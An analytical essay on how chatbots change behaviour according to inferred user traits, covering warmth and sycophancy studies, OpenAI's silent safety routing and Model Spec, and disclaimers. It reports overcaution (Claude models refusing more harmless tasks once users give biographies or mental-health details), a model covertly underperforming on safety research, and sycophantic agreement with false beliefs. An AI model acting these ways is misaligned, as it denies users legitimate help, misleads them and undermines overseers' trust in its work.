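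He proposes hiding the reminders, which would conceal the change in behaviour without preventing it. He also demands that Claude behave the same way however long the conversation lasts, and this addresses the real fault. The reminders were supposed to hold Claude to its instructions, but if Claude has been admiring someone's theory for three hours, a sudden return to those instructions feels like a betrayal, even if the new reply is better. The correction would have upset fewer people if Claude had been mildly sceptical from the first message.

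Anthropic has moved some way towards that without abandoning the reminder. Its *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026), which covers the January prompt, tells Claude from the start to watch for signs of mania or psychosis and to take "a consistent approach of care" throughout. It adds that reasonable disagreement with Claude is not a sign that a user is losing touch with reality, which answers one of the complaints. The prompt asks Claude to be warm but still willing to push back, and it neither bans praise nor orders Claude to criticise every theory.

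In the same revision, Anthropic added the long conversation reminder to its published list of reminders, explaining that it helps Claude remember its instructions. The reminder was still listed in September 2026, but without its wording, so users can't check whether the passages that offended people in 2025 have been removed. Since July, users have also been able to set break reminders and quiet hours, according to Anthropic's release notes (2026).

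### Warmth can cost accuracy

A policy can easily require the facts to stay constant while the tone varies, but a model's facts and tone may not be separable. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this with five models: Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer while keeping the same content. They then trained the models on these rewrites and asked them questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

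The warmer models made more mistakes on all four sets of questions. Their error rates were 7.43 percentage points higher on average than those of the original models, which ranged from 4% to 35%. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness. The warmer models were also more likely to agree with a mistaken user. In one reply, a warm model comforted a dejected user and then agreed that the Earth is flat. The gap in error rates was 11 points when the user included a wrong belief in the question, and 12.1 points when the user also expressed emotion.

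Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. They trained three of the models on a cold, neutral version of the same replies, and accuracy mostly held steady or improved, so the training process alone did not cause the gap. Shorter answers explained little of it. Scores for general knowledge and mathematics barely changed except in the smallest model, so a developer relying on standard tests could easily miss the problem.

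The experiment tested only five models, all from 2024. The results don't show that warmth must reduce accuracy, since developers now use more sophisticated training. Anthropic reports that its three Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1 in automated audits for sycophancy and encouraging delusions, but it suspects that warmth still makes them somewhat less willing to disagree. Instructing a model to be warmer also sometimes lowered accuracy, though the effect was smaller and less consistent than that of training it to be warmer.

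A system that becomes warmer when it detects sadness combines the two conditions under which the models in this experiment made the most mistakes. It may therefore give less accurate answers to users who are already unhappy.

### Who gets the worse answer

A model can also give a worse answer because of something it infers about the user from an incidental detail. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), every model tested did worse to some degree for users who seemed to have less education or weaker English. People who fitted both descriptions and came from outside the United States fared worst. The difference was much smaller for users from abroad with more formal education. Claude also withheld information more often from less educated users. The models in that study are more than two years old, and current ones may do better or worse.

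*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) gives more recent figures for how often models refuse tasks when given a short biography of the user. The models were working as agents, which carry out tasks instead of only talking. In some runs, the biography also mentioned a mental health condition. The table shows how often three Claude models refused harmless tasks.

| Model | No biography | Biography | Biography with a mental health condition |
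|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 13.1% | 15.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |

More than half of the increase for Opus and Haiku came from the biography alone, with no mention of mental health, so the models were partly reacting to the presence of personal details. Most models also refused more harmful tasks, which is a benefit. But someone who has told an assistant about their depression might find it less willing to do ordinary work, and would probably never realise that the disclosure was the reason.

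In September 2026, Haiku 4.5 was still a current Anthropic model, but Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 had succeeded the other two. It would be easy to repeat the test on Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, because the assistant should do harmless tasks for everyone, which gives the test a clear standard.

### When the same treatment fails people

The main objection to consistency is that treating everyone identically can hurt some people. A marathon runner may reasonably ask for a daily calorie target, but the answer could harm someone with anorexia who asks in the same words. An assistant that must treat them alike will fail one of them. Evidence also supports the general point. Information about the user raised safety ratings in the PENGUIN benchmark, and OpenAI reported safer replies after it let ChatGPT use context from earlier chats.

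Developers have already accepted some exceptions to uniform behaviour. OpenAI says it originally specified a single ideal behaviour for all ChatGPT users and later added protections for those it knew were under 18. Few people would want those protections removed.

The usual reply is that consistency requires the same standard for everyone, and a standard can take account of what people say. A doctor who asks every patient about allergies before prescribing penicillin treats them all alike, even though some get a different drug. Anthropic handles the calorie question this way. If a user shows signs of disordered eating, Claude should give no precise numbers for diet or exercise for the rest of the conversation. Claude would therefore give the runner a target, but would help the person who has described skipping meals for a week without giving one.

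This answer works well for facts and values, because neither person's circumstances give the assistant a reason to lie or to care less. It works only partly for permissions. The assistant has to judge what counts as "signs of disordered eating", and it may withhold the numbers for the rest of the chat from a runner who jokes about living on black coffee. If the rule is published, that runner can at least find out what probably happened and start again.

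The reply doesn't work for people who don't disclose their condition in the current conversation. Someone who never mentions their anorexia will get the calorie target, and someone who described it last week in a separate chat may get it too. The assistant could ask everyone a question or two before giving such numbers, but this would annoy many runners. Otherwise, the developer can protect these people only by carrying information from one conversation to the next and acting on what the system infers from it.

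## Changing behaviour without telling the user

A developer that changes an assistant's behaviour according to inferred use also has to decide whether to tell the user. In September 2025, OpenAI began moving some ChatGPT messages to a different model without saying so in the chat. Users noticed within weeks, and the dispute that followed shows what people object to when an assistant changes without notice, and how little a company may disclose.

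### The ChatGPT routing dispute

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI previews new safety features for ChatGPT* (2025) explains that GPT-5 arrived in August 2025 with a router, which analysed each prompt and picked the model best equipped to answer it, though customers could also choose a model themselves. On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the router would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those in which the user showed acute distress, to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. It would do so even if the user had selected a different model. Reece (2025), a blogger, approved, arguing that a mental health problem deserves the best reasoning model just as other hard problems do.

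On 27 September, a user reported on X that ChatGPT was passing messages to a model OpenAI had never documented. It appeared in the chats' technical data as gpt-5-chat-safety. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT did not notify users of the switch, and that it appeared to have another hidden model for prompts that might be requests for something illegal.

*Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025), published a day later, examined 48 exchanges, many of them with a ChatGPT persona called Nexus. Of two almost identical requests, "Distil that last reply for me" went to the ordinary GPT-5, while "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to the safety model. Lex concluded that the router reacted to any sign of a personal relationship with the assistant, whether or not the user was distressed.

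The data can't support a conclusion that broad. Lex classified only the messages that had triggered the safety model, so we don't know how many affectionate messages the router left alone. One pair of requests is also weak evidence about wording. If the router had switched half of all messages at random, a pair would produce this result a quarter of the time. Five pairs in a row would do so only about once in a thousand, and Lex could have run that test in fresh chats. Still, "That's amazing, Nexus" expresses no distress, so the router was either making mistakes or screening for something broader than distress.

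On 28 September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI had started testing a safety routing system that might change models mid-chat when a conversation touched on the broader category of "sensitive and emotional topics" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The replacement could be a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed to respond with extra care. Turley compared this to the way ChatGPT already sent difficult questions to reasoning models.

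The router worked message by message, and each switch was temporary. Suppose someone who had picked GPT-4o asked for a stew recipe, then mentioned that their late mother used to make it, then asked how hot the oven should be. GPT-4o would answer the recipe question, the safety model might answer the remark about the mother, and GPT-4o would answer the oven question. The user would see what looked like one assistant, with a more cautious tone in the second reply than in the other two.

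Critics said that OpenAI had announced a measure for acute distress and applied it to ordinary emotion. The announcement covered sensitive conversations and mentioned acute distress only as an example. But it gave readers no reason to expect that thanking ChatGPT warmly might count as sensitive, and heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* noted that even Turley's statement left the threshold unclear.

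Many of the angriest users were paying subscribers. Nield, in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, reported that they could not turn the routing off, and quoted one who called the model menu "basically UI theater". Others felt that OpenAI was treating adults like children. But according to aggregoctt's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*, many experts and users welcomed the new safety features, which also included parental controls.

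### What users can find out

Turley said that "ChatGPT will tell you which model is active when asked," but this helps only people who already suspect a switch. The router also chooses a model for each message, including the user's question. If it has returned to GPT-4o by then, the truthful answer is GPT-4o, even though the safety model wrote the reply that made the user ask. The question could also trigger a switch, since The Decoder reported that prompts about the model's persona or awareness did so.

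In October 2025, OpenAI changed which model received sensitive parts of conversations. If the user had selected a non-reasoning model or the setting that lets ChatGPT choose, those parts now went to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model. OpenAI said this would provide helpful responses more quickly. It did not announce that ChatGPT would tell users about the switch.

OpenAI retired the models in the original dispute, GPT-4o, GPT-5 Instant and GPT-5 Thinking, from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, so users can no longer pick GPT-4o there and get GPT-5 instead. OpenAI does not appear to have said which models now receive sensitive messages, or to have replaced Turley's rule that users must ask. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the company's own notes, does not mention safety routing in its entries from March to November, though it covers smaller matters, such as an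 October update that made GPT-6 less flattering for people on free and cheaper plans.

A user who asks for the model's name would still miss much of what OpenAI does now. OpenAI's safety summaries, introduced in May 2026, can make ChatGPT more cautious because of something the user said in an earlier chat. The same model may write both the ordinary and the cautious reply, so the user could not detect the change from the model's name.

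### The case for silence

Someone may type "I can't do this any more" at one in the morning and mean that they want to die. If ChatGPT then notifies them that it has moved them to a safety model, they may feel that they have said something shameful and close the window. Some people confide in an assistant because they expect it not to judge them or act on what they say. A notice can undermine that expectation when it is most important to keep them talking.

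This is a serious argument, but it depends on how the developer words the notice. A small label with the model's name contains no accusation. Users can also sometimes tell what the system has inferred without a notice. OpenAI designed its responses to people in acute distress to point them to crisis resources where appropriate, and someone who suddenly receives a helpline number will understand what the system has inferred about them.

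A notice can also teach people to evade the system. Someone who wants details of a suicide method could keep rewording the request until the notice disappeared. Most people who dislike the switch just want their usual model back, and they would learn to write without affection or sadness. The system would then lose the signs it relies on, and lonely people would have to hide their feelings from the assistant they had chosen to confide in. But people can learn to evade the system without notices. Lex's two published requests suggest how to avoid the safety model.

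Another argument against telling users is that the system will sometimes guess wrong. A user who is repeatedly notified that ChatGPT has changed its behaviour because it mistook them for someone in crisis will probably start to ignore the notices, including one that matters. Developers also have a self-interested reason to like this argument, because silence spares them more embarrassment the more often their system is wrong.

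Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on accuracy. Let p be the share of flags that are correct, h the harm a notice does to someone in real distress, and b its net benefit to someone the system has wrongly flagged, who gains the chance to correct it but has to put up with the interruption. A notice does more good than harm overall when

(1 − p) × b > p × h,

which means that h must be less than (1 − p)/p times b. If only 4% of flags are correct, as with the classifier assumed earlier that had 99% specificity, silence is better only if a notice harms a distressed person more than 24 times as much as it helps a wrongly flagged one. If 82% are correct, silence is better as soon as h exceeds about a fifth of b. Silence is therefore easier to defend for an accurate system than for a poor one. The calculation doesn't settle the matter, though, because h could be very large if even a few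 suicidal people broke off the conversation.

The most intuitive argument for not telling the user is that people adjust to each other all the time without announcing it. A friend who sees you have been crying stops teasing you, and it would be strange if they announced it first. The comparison works well for an assistant that softens its own tone, but less well for routing, which is more like a friend leaving the room and sending in a colleague who has read the conversation. A helpline volunteer who hands a caller to a supervisor normally says so. You can also hear a friend's voice change and tell them to stop, whereas someone reading text may not be sure anything has changed.

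### The case against silence

If the person who typed "I can't do this any more" meant their night shifts, a visible switch lets them say so. If the switch is silent, they see only that the assistant has turned formal, and they may decide that they were too needy or that it has lost interest in them. They also can't report a false alarm they can't see, so the developer loses reports that would help to measure and reduce these errors.

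When users aren't told that the model has changed, they also credit replies to the wrong one. Many people chose GPT-4o for its manner in emotional conversations, which were the ones the router was most likely to send to another model. Suppose someone sends 100 messages in a week, 20 of them emotional, and the safety model answers 15 of those 20. GPT-4o has written 85% of the replies, but only a quarter of the ones this person cares about. They may blame GPT-4o for the safety model's coldness, or trust it more because of the safety model's careful answers. A researcher who tests GPT-4o through ChatGPT could make the same mistake and report that it handles distress well.

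There is an objection to silent routing even when the system has guessed correctly and the new reply is better, because adults ordinarily have a say in who helps them with their problems. Silent routing denied ChatGPT's users that choice. If told, some would have accepted the switch, some would have taken their troubles to a friend or another service, and some would have kept asking about spreadsheets but stopped mentioning their divorce.

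OpenAI could fairly defend unannounced changes in emergencies, because someone in acute danger may not be able to choose well, and doctors treat unconscious patients without waiting for consent. But "sensitive and emotional topics" go well beyond emergencies and cover a large part of most people's lives. Even for emergencies, a developer can ask people in advance, while they are well, what they would want.

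OpenAI could also fairly say that subscribers never bought a permanent right to one model, since companies often update and retire models. But OpenAI announces those changes, so subscribers who dislike them can cancel.

### Secret rules and published rules

Not telling users each time an assistant changes its behaviour is different from keeping the rules for those changes secret, and this difference weakens much of the case for silence. Drivers caught by a speed camera may not find out until a letter arrives, but few people find this sinister, because the speed limit was on a sign. A secret limit would be outrageous even if the police told drivers about each offence at once.

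None of the arguments for silence supports a rule that users can't find out about at all. Shame and interruption are reasons not to put a notice in the middle of a painful conversation, but users could still read about the rule on a help page without being interrupted. The risk of evasion may justify keeping the exact triggers private, but users can know that routing exists, roughly what triggers it and what it changes without learning which words to avoid.

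Publishing the rule also lets outsiders tell a mistake from a policy. Sending "That's amazing, Nexus" to a safety model is an error if the rule covers only acute distress, but it follows the rule if the rule covers anything emotional, and critics should then object to the rule itself. Users could not tell which was the case until Turley's statement.

OpenAI only partly disclosed what it was doing in September 2025. The company had said in advance that it would route some messages to a different model, overriding the user's choice. It had not said how broad a range of messages this would affect, or that the test had begun. A month later, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, promised ChatGPT users transparency about the "important rules and reasons behind our models' behavior", and further transparency when OpenAI adapted that behaviour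 in significant ways. Overriding an adult's choice of model whenever they become emotional is surely significant. However, the promise concerns rules, so OpenAI could keep it without ever telling users when a particular message had been switched to another model.

Publishing a rule doesn't fully resolve the objection to changing behaviour silently. Most people don't read help pages, and someone who has read the rule still can't tell whether it explains a particular odd reply. A developer could put a small mark beside each reply that users can click to see which model wrote it and whether a safety system was involved. The mark wouldn't interrupt anyone, and a puzzled user could still check it the next day. It would also settle the question that Turley's rule leaves open, because it would stay attached to the reply it describes.

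### Tone, quality and permissions

What the assistant changes also matters. If it infers that a user is grieving and answers more gently without changing the content, a wrong guess does little harm. The user can see the whole change in the reply and can ask the assistant to return to its earlier tone.

Quality is harder for users to see. OpenAI presented routing as an improvement. It probably was one for people in crisis, because clinicians had found fewer undesired replies from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. That result doesn't show whether routing helped a user who was happily chatting to Nexus. A more restrictive model may be worse at what that user wanted, as the subscribers who complained of inferior models believed.

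An unannounced improvement still misleads people about which model they are using, but an unannounced decline does more damage because people keep relying on the work. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right.

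An assistant that leaves something out because it has inferred a risk should make clear that its answer is incomplete, though it can withhold the reason for the moment. Suppose a user who has been talking about a bad month asks how much paracetamol they can take for toothache. The assistant infers a risk of overdose and gives general advice about pain relief, with no amounts. If it doesn't mention the omission, the user may assume that the dose isn't important and guess. It should instead say that it is leaving out amounts and that the packet or a pharmacist can supply them, so that a person with toothache knows where to look. Saying this doesn't reveal a method or call the user suicidal.

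### The Model Spec on context

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the revision was needed because, as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand what people intend as well as the instructions they type. The revision added a section called "Consider context carefully", which covers what a model should do with earlier conversations, memories, files and tool results. This section is the closest thing OpenAI has published to a rule on acting on inferences about users.

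The model should keep what a user has said separate from what it has inferred. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German account of the section, adds that a single request doesn't become a lasting preference unless the user says so. For example, if a user once asked for a blunt opinion of a poem, the model shouldn't assume they want bluntness about their marriage. Before using context, the model should weigh the benefit against the risk that the information is out of date or misread, or that the wrong person will see the result. In one of OpenAI's examples, a woman has told ChatGPT that she is pregnant, and it must not reveal this when it later drafts a message to her colleagues.

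When something is unclear or sensitive, or a mistake would be serious, the assistant should state its assumption or ask, rather than silently decide. OpenAI's example is an agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user if a supplier's bank details have changed. An inference that someone is suicidal is at least as sensitive as bank details, so by the same reasoning the assistant should usually ask.

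Explicit instructions outrank inferred preferences from the same or a lower level of authority. A user who says "Talk to me normally" should therefore get a normal tone, even if the model has inferred from earlier chats that they like to be soothed. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) mentions a related limit. Users can ask the model to take a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one merely because it infers that they want to hear it. This matters in therapy-like use, where someone describing a quarrel often seems to want an ally.

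*OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, gives the example of a user who has asked the assistant not to let them order sweets on impulse and now wants a lava cake. Ordering it straight away would ignore the earlier request, while flatly refusing would give that request too much weight. OpenAI wants the model to ask whether the user is making a deliberate exception or would rather wait a little.

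When a user asks how the model used context, it should also answer fully and accurately, and it must not claim to have stored, deleted or forgotten something unless it knows that it has. KIberblick suggests that users test the rule by asking ChatGPT why it personalised an answer. The test is worth trying, but a language model can produce a plausible explanation of its reply that isn't the real one.

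The October 2025 version had no such section, but it already let models act on inferences. OpenAI ranks the instructions in the Spec by authority, and the lowest rank, called guidelines, can be overridden by implicit signs of what the user wants, including their history. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly permitted swearing. OpenAI made as many of the instructions guidelines as it could, to avoid being paternalistic. Personalisation could not override anything ranked higher. If the model couldn't tell whether a user had changed the subject, it was supposed to lean towards treating earlier context as still relevant.

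| Question | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Can an inference change default behaviour? | Yes, at the level of guidelines | Yes, at the level of guidelines |
| What limits it? | Personalisation can't override higher-ranked rules | Inferred preferences also can't override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank |
| When should the model check? | It should ask clarifying questions "as appropriate" | It should state its assumption or ask if the matter is unclear, sensitive or costly |
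| What are users promised? | Transparency about important rules and significant adaptations | The important rules and reasons, and full answers about how the model used context |

The new version is better for users, mainly because it covers the individual reply as well as the general rule. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, sees less change and considers it philosophically and practically similar to the old one. He summarises its advice on context as using it to adjust without overgeneralising or giving away private information, and working it in "silently or naturally" when possible. He responds to that advice with "Sure." Under the Spec, then, the assistant should still usually adapt without saying so, but be open about sensitive assumptions and when users ask.

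Mowshowitz's main criticism is that in many of the new examples, several considerations all support the same answer, so no one can learn from them what to do when considerations conflict. The pregnancy example fits that description, because no sensible assistant would announce a user's pregnancy to her office.

A harder case is a user who talked about despair on Sunday and asks on Wednesday how to make sure their sister gets all their passwords. The assumption that the user may be suicidal is sensitive, which favours raising it openly. But "You seemed suicidal on Sunday" could feel like surveillance, and working the context in naturally would mean helping and asking what prompted the question. If the user replies, "Why do you want to know?", the assistant should mention Sunday, under the rule on truthful answers. It seems right to start with a tactful question and tell the whole truth if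 the user asks for it.

Whether ChatGPT would do this is uncertain. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, which governs how models behave but not which model receives a message. A router makes that choice, and it could switch models without notifying the user even if every model followed all the rules on context. A model also can't accurately report a classifier's decision unless the developer passes that decision on to it.

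Explicit instructions take priority over inferred preferences, but they don't let users opt out of safety measures, because OpenAI can set system-level rules that no user can override. If someone writes "I'm fine, stop treating me as a suicide risk", there may be good reason for the system not to comply. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". It has not explained how that warning applies when a separate system makes a decision about danger.

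## Stating limits and letting users declare the use

A developer can avoid much of the guesswork by telling everyone what the assistant cannot do, or by letting users say what they want from it. But stated limits help only if users read and understand them, and the second approach depends on users declaring their use and on that declaration staying accurate.

### What an honest statement would cover

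A developer can state an assistant's limits in a standing notice on the screen or on a help page. Milwaukee's public radio station, WUWM (2026), showed one on ChatGPT's home screen that told users they were agreeing to terms and conditions. A user could not learn from it whether ChatGPT can call an ambulance. A reminder appears at intervals, whatever the user is talking about, and some American states now require one for certain chatbots. A developer can also train the assistant to state a limit when it matters. If someone who chats every night signs off with "You'll notice if I don't turn up tomorrow, won't you?", the assistant can answer "I can't check on you tomorrow" and ask who could.

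People who use AI for emotional support seem to want this kind of candour. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had turned to a chatbot for support. Respondents rated the importance of seven qualities. Honesty about uncertainty and limitations came first, at 4.46 out of 5, and openness about the limits of privacy came second, at 4.34. Warmth came last, though it still scored 3.99.

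An honest statement of the assistant's limits would start with its lack of a licence. No professional body has examined it as a therapist, and none can discipline it for bad advice. It also owes the user no professional confidentiality, so it should not promise any. In the survey, people whose chatbot had promised confidentiality tended to rely on the chatbot more (a correlation of 0.28), although heavy users may have had more chances to hear such a promise.

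It is harder to say truthfully what the assistant can do in an emergency. "I can't call anyone" may be true of the model writing the reply, but it would mislead ChatGPT users, because OpenAI's staff can alert a trusted contact. A better version is "I can't call an ambulance, but if you have named a trusted contact, OpenAI may alert them." Anthropic tells Claude's users that helpline staff cannot see their conversations, so anyone who calls must explain the problem again.

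A statement about memory can overstate or understate what an assistant will remember. One person in the survey felt worse when ChatGPT forgot what they had told it. But "I won't remember this" would be false if ChatGPT carried a safety summary into the next chat. Developers have to match the wording to the product and its settings, and revise it whenever either changes.

### Whether notices work

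Models used to state some of these limits unprompted much more often. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models from 2022 to 2025, three times each. Explicit disclaimers, such as a statement that the model was not qualified to give medical advice, appeared in 26.3% of answers in 2022 and 0.97% in 2025. Advice to see a doctor did not count as a disclaimer, so an answer without one could still be cautious.

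The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but disclaimers also became rarer between versions of Google's Gemini Flash, falling from 57.2% of answers in version 1.5 to 2.1% in version 2.0. GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers to mental health questions, while three of the four models from 2025 never did. Sharma and colleagues used the models through programming interfaces, so they would not have seen any notice that an app displays beside the chat.

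Users may not have lost much protection. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) tested 115 people's reactions to 15 invented chatbot answers about problems such as chest pain and heartburn. The share who said they would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% across answers with a disclaimer, and from 41% to 89% across those without one. The answers also differed in accuracy and tone, so the disclaimer's effect can't be isolated. In one, the chatbot told a person to ignore their heartburn because heartburn is never dangerous, then added that this was no substitute for a professional opinion. Most participants wanted a second opinion on that answer, but most had also recognised the advice as wrong.

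The experimental evidence is clearer on labels saying that a chatbot is AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent one. When the label also disclosed that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and quoted its instructions, support rose by only 6.3 points. The basic label gave people almost no new information, since 98–99% of each group knew they had been talking to AI.

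Warning users doesn't always help, though. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real quarrel with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. These people trusted it slightly less, but the researchers detected no change in how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. A small effect on how right they felt, up to about a fifth of a standard deviation, is still possible.

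The results may differ because the first disclosure described what the chatbot was doing in that very conversation, while the second described what it might do. People may also find it easier to discount an argument about a policy than reassurance that they behaved well. But specific warnings may not be enough to change behaviour. Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser tool in which a separate AI model checked each reply and flagged problems such as flattery or overconfidence. After two weeks, nearly all said they were more aware of the risks, but the researchers could not discern a consistent change in behaviour.

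Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in a February 2026 opinion paper, summarised in the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, that reminding users a chatbot isn't human may even do harm. People who form attachments to chatbots already know this, they say. Many confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them, and confiding tends to deepen attachment. For someone isolated, the reminder may mainly emphasise that no person is there. The researchers also fear that it could encourage a suicidal user who wants to leave this reality and join the chatbot. They cite existing studies but did not test reminders themselves, and they think reminders may be less harmful in less emotional conversations.

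"I can't check on you tomorrow" could hurt an isolated person too. But it corrects a belief that might be dangerous, whereas most users don't need to hear that ChatGPT is a machine. It also leads naturally to asking who could check on them. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people whose chatbot had suggested professional or crisis support were no more likely to have contacted a professional. Those whose chatbot had suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of having contacted someone they trusted. This is only a correlation, and chatbots may have suggested friends mostly to people who had mentioned having some. Still, it is sensible to follow the statement with a question such as "Could your sister ring you in the morning?"

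Assistants often fail to state their limits when a user in crisis refuses outside help. For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September, without the standing instructions that consumer apps add. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then refused any outside help the chatbot suggested. After a refusal, the chatbots acknowledged their own limitations in 35.5% of replies on average. In four of the five product lines with two versions, the newer one did so less often. After one refusal, Claude Opus 5 asked about the user's safety but also said, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere". A frightened person could easily take that as a promise to watch over them.

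None of these experiments tested whether a limit stated at the right moment leads people to seek help. A developer could test this by randomly varying the statement among consenting users and asking them a week later whom they had contacted and whether the statement had made them feel abandoned.

### Ways to declare a use

Users can already declare a good deal, mostly by changing settings. In ChatGPT they can choose a preset personality or write custom instructions, which apply to later chats until the user changes them. The table shows the main options.

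| What the user does | What changes | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Opens ChatGPT's Health space | Health chats, memories and files stay separate, and answers can draw on medical records the user connects | OpenAI's fixed safety rules |
| Chooses a personality | Manner, for example friendlier or brisker | A request in the chat, or the fixed rules |
| Writes custom instructions | Tone, depth, format or point of view | A later request in the chat, or the fixed rules |
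| Gives an age | The teenage version restricts romantic roleplay, among other things | Age prediction, unless an adult proves their age |
| Answers a clarifying question | The replies that follow | The user's next message, or the fixed rules |

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that ChatGPT can infer a preferred tone from hints, but should depart from its defaults on truthfulness and objectivity only if the user explicitly asks, because those defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". Someone who chooses a friendly personality should therefore get the same facts in friendlier words.

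Users declare a use most clearly when they open a separate product for it. The developer can also state limits there. OpenAI says that Health supports medical care and is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". But people don't always switch products when their purpose changes. The first version of Health required users to visit a separate space to get the full benefit, and OpenAI found in early testing that health questions often arose naturally. According to OpenAI, if ChatGPT infers that someone is asking a health question in an ordinary chat, it may offer to continue in Health, and the user decides whether to switch.

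Even a user who opens the right space may not use it as its designers assumed. OpenAI intends the connected version of Health for people's own records, and tells anyone exploring another person's information to use a separate account or project. A daughter who asks about her mother's tablets and then about her own insomnia would have to switch spaces between questions. The assistant also still needs to detect a crisis after a user opens a health product, as the missing suicide banners in ChatGPT Health showed.

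### Asking in the chat

An assistant can find out what a user wants by asking, without offering a menu. Suppose a user writes that their brother hasn't spoken to them since their father's funeral, and that the solicitor wants both of them to sign the house papers by Friday. The assistant asks, "Do you want to talk this through, or do you want practical help?" The user asks for practical help.

The assistant now knows what to do first. It can suggest asking the solicitor what happens if one signature is late, and draft a short message to the brother. It doesn't have to ask about the funeral, although it can still be kind. But it still doesn't know whether the brother is being unreasonable, so the message shouldn't assume that he is.

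It is also unclear how long the user's answer should apply. If the user reads the draft and replies, "He'll ignore it. I don't know why I bother with any of it," an assistant that still follows the choice of "practical help" will offer a better opening line. It should instead ask what "any of it" means and, if the answer is worrying, ask directly about suicide. By the following week, the choice should count for very little, because someone who wanted help with a deadline may want to talk about their father once the papers are signed.

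If the user had chosen to talk, the assistant should have listened first and saved the advice about signatures for later. Choosing to talk would not have meant that the user wanted to be told the brother was selfish. The assistant should still have mentioned the Friday deadline before the conversation ended. Some users will answer "both" or "I don't know", and the assistant might then deal with the deadline in a sentence or two before asking about the brother.

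Asking every time would be exhausting. Let q be the chance that the assistant's best guess about what the user wants is wrong, W the harm done by a reply based on the wrong guess, and Q the nuisance of a question. Asking is worthwhile when

q × W > Q.

If a wrong reply is five times as bad as an unnecessary question, the assistant should ask when its guess has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. That chance might be 40% for the message about the brother. For a programmer whose test has just failed for the ninth time, it might be 2%, so the assistant should work on the bug without asking. These numbers are invented, but they show why the same question can seem considerate in one chat and obtuse in another. Respondents to the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues rated being asked what kind of help they wanted at 4.07 out of 5 for importance, slightly above warmth.

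### When people don't declare a crisis

Some people in danger don't think they qualify for help. In that survey, 27.7% had turned to AI partly because they didn't consider their problem serious enough for a professional. To press a button marked "I'm in crisis", they would have to claim more than they believe. Another 21.3% (the groups may overlap) were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional, and pressing the button would mean taking that risk. One of them, who cared for a husband with Alzheimer's, worried that nobody would look after him if they went into hospital.

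Others may feel that they have already asked for help. People interviewed and surveyed for *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) saw turning to a chatbot in a mental health crisis as seeking help, and in the moment tended to prefer AI to human support. They would have little reason to look for a setting that might refer them to someone else.

Users may also declare a use that keeps them from getting outside help. In Nepal and colleagues' scripted conversations, the simulated user turned down a referral with "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". The user's preference was clear, but the chatbots responded to it differently. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash was usually still recommending it after the tenth. However, the Claude models kept asking about the user's safety, which Gemini rarely did once the user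 had changed the subject.

Nepal and colleagues don't claim to know how persistent a chatbot should be. But only 2% of the 8,818 replies urging the user to seek help included a question about what was stopping them. By asking this, an assistant can accept the user's wish to keep talking and still encourage them to get other help. The carer might answer that they are worried about their husband, and the assistant could help them work out who could stay with him.

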